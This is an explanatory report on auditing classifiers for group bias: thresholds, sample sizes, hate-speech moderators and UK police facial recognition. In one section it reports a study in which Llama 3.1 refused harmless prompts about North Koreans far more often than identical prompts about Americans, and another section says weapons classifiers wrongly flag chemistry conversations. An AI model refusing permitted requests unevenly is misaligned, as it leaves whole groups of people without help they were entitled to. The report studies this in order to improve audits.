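The ranking of groups also depended on the dataset. On Civil Comments, comments about Black people and LGBTQIA+ people had the two lowest pinned AUCs for every service except Google's. But on HateXplain, LGBTQIA+ people had the highest pinned AUC for Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Pinned AUC covers all thresholds, so the threshold can't explain the reversal. The comments or their labels must differ between the datasets, and a result from one is weak evidence of how a service treats a group on another website.

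Hartmann and colleagues also wrote 34 pairs of neutral terms for a marginalised group and a dominant one, swapped the terms within a sentence and compared the scores. This avoids the problem of inframarginality, because the compared sentences differ only in the group they mention. They concluded that the services often rely on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also wrongly flagged slurs reclaimed by members of a group, and replies that challenge hate speech.

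A change in score affects a user only if it crosses the threshold. If swapping one word in a harmless sentence raises its score from 0.2 to 0.4, a classifier with a threshold of 0.3 wrongly flags the new version only. At a threshold of 0.1 it flags both versions, and at 0.6 it flags neither. An operator should therefore use the swap test to compare decisions at its own threshold as well as scores.

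The services have changed since 2024, and the OpenAI moderation model described earlier, dated 26 September 2024, is newer than the audit. Most earlier research also tested only English. Hartmann and colleagues report that studies of languages such as Hindi and Arabic often found that classifiers performed worse in those languages than in English.

### Refusals that a bias audit throws away

A language model can also treat groups differently by refusing to answer. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models two sets of prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set, they asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to the person. In the other, they asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance. Each model gave 60 responses per nationality in each set.

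Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters, refused often.

| Llama 3.1 | North Korean: refused | American: refused | North Korean: answered | American: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel? | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| What action should be taken? | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 27 of 60 |

This test had no numerical threshold, only the model's own tendency to refuse. The study didn't measure how close each answered prompt came to a refusal, so it can't show what a less cautious version of Llama would do. But the second set of prompts drew more refusals for both nationalities, and the gap remained. The ratio of refusals for North Koreans to refusals for Americans fell from 2.15 to 1.76, mainly because the rate for North Koreans could hardly go any higher. But Americans went from getting 2.4 times as many answers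 as North Koreans to getting 13.5 times as many.

Many bias audits would miss this because they discard refusals before scoring the rest of the text. Kashif and colleagues included the refusals and tried seven ways of measuring bias, among them word lists, a toxicity classifier and language models acting as judges. None detected the gap in refusals. Most scored a polite refusal as unbiased text, which made the group with more refusals look better treated.

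On the first set of prompts, one judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. The three models together gave 137 answers about North Koreans and 160 about Americans, out of 180 each. If the judge had found no bias in any of the refusals, including them would have reduced the ratio to 2.38 × (137/180) / (160/180), or 2.04. The measured ratio with refusals included was 2.03.

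One word list appeared to detect the gap, but only because it contained the word "can" and its software split "can't" into "can" and "t". Removing that entry eliminated the effect. A better judge wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still evaluate one response at a time and couldn't compare refusal rates between groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias of the answers. The same applies to a safety classifier that blocks requests before they reach the language model, because an audit of the model's answers would omit everyone whose request was blocked.

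Counting refusals also needs care. Kashif and colleagues found that their original search pattern had missed 20 refusals because these used a curly apostrophe in "can't". All 20 concerned North Koreans. Without a correction, the ratio on the second set would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

The study is good evidence that audits can miss a disparity, but weak evidence about how common such disparities are. Only one small model refused anything, and the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bias. Some refusals may have been due to sanctions on North Korea rather than prejudice. The researchers also didn't judge which refusals were justified, so the figures are refusal rates, not false positive rates.

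### Chemists and security researchers

A group can also consist of people who ask about the same subject. Anthropic's weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 3.4% of chemistry conversations, a far higher rate than for conversations in general, but this result comes from only one pair of thresholds. Higher thresholds would reduce false alarms for chemists, but they would probably close the gap only if they were so high that the classifiers caught very little.

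The gap in false positive rates between security researchers and other users depends partly on policy. If a company starts to permit searches for software vulnerabilities, flags on those searches that used to be correct become false positives. Comparing false positive rates before and after the change would therefore require relabeling the old requests under the new policy.

Operators can usually tell the subject from the request, so they can audit these groups without guessing anyone's ethnicity or religion. But benchmarks often report only overall error rates, and Safety-Flag, used earlier to compare moderators, gives no breakdown by group.

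### Why most audits can't answer the threshold question

To find out whether a gap between groups would remain at a different threshold, an auditor needs the scores, or at least each group's error rates at several thresholds. An AUROC for each group is not enough. Audits often give only one yes-or-no decision per item.

Many audits also have too few items from each group. With 200 harmless comments per group, as in the ToxiGen test on Jewish people, two groups with the same true false positive rate of 10% could have measured rates six percentage points apart by chance. An auditor would need about 700 harmless items per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 15%. Audits need far more items when error rates are low. Detecting a difference between 0.05% and 0.15% would take about 16,000 harmless items per group, even though one rate is three times the other.

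### A police threshold raised and then lowered

One unusually detailed test concerns face search rather than moderation. British police use software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs, and it returns the photographs whose similarity scores are high enough. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

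The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how the software performed with pictures of 401 people and a database of about 180,000 photographs. A false positive here is a search that returns someone when the person in the picture is not in the database. Recall is how often the software finds the person in the picture when that person is in the database.

| Threshold | False positive rate (Asian, Black, white) | Recall (Asian, Black, white) |
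|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 43.7%, 51.0%, 11.6% | 100%, 99.8%, 99.7% |
| 0.75 | 18.6%, 23.7%, 2.4% | 100%, 99.5%, 99.1% |
| 0.80 | 4.0%, 5.5%, 0.04% | 99.4%, 99.2%, 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.2%, 0.6%, 0% | 99.2%, 96.8%, 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 97.9%, 86.9%, 91.3% |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the gap in false positives but created one in recall. When the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the ratio and the difference between Black and white women's false positive rates moved in opposite directions, as in the census study of screening systems. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women, a ratio of about 5 and a difference of about 57 percentage points. At 0.80, they were 9.9% and 0.1%, a ratio of almost 100 and a difference of about 10 points.

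A false positive harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in the pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested. Black women would make up 9% of those matches, although they account for 1% of the arrests in its figures.

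The test also suggests 0.85 as a compromise. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 16 correct matches and prevent 25 false positives. Raising it again to 0.90 would lose another 55 correct matches and prevent only two more false positives. On these photographs, the second step would make sense only if a false positive was more than 27 times as bad as a missed match.

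These rates won't carry over directly to police work. The real database is about 100 times as large, so each search has many more chances of a false match. If every photograph were equally likely to cause one, the overall false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19%. But pictures from security cameras are often worse than the test photographs and may produce lower scores.

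The Home Office received draft findings of bias in facial recognition technology in March 2024, and ministers learned of them that October, according to Jones (2026), in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament. Mark Wilding and Daniel Boffey, who obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and the council then ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

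The police inspectorate has since described the change, which the laboratory's report and the Home Office's summary don't mention. According to the inspectorate's report, as summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the higher threshold reduced both false positives and successful matches. The article dates both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only about a year later, a delay that a deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

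According to the council's documents, the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be 10,500 fewer searches with a result each month. But false matches also count as potential matches, so the figure doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, while the police lost three-quarters of their results. Either most of the lost results were false, or real pictures score much lower than the test photographs, or both.

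The police needed to know how many of the lost matches would have identified the right person and how much harm false matches caused, but they apparently had little information about either. Biometric Update reports that forces generally couldn't show that face search had improved their performance, and that inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The forces' complaints were evidence of a drawback, but people wrongly returned by a search were unlikely to complain, because they may never find out.

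Human review reduces the harm of a false match. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigator must check each potential match and look for other evidence before acting. Inspectors found that investigators didn't always do so. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says the police need to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest.

According to *Police*, a second written answer (Jones, 2026), one chief constable sets the threshold for every force, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold was. But the Home Office says the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, that level of recall required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false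 positives were large.

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that can run "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". That claim depends on the setting and on the size of the test. Even the old software had no statistically significant gap in false positives at a threshold of 0.85, partly because a test of 401 people was too small to detect small differences. If the police again lower the threshold to get more matches, they will need to compare the groups at the new setting, because the earlier result will no longer apply.
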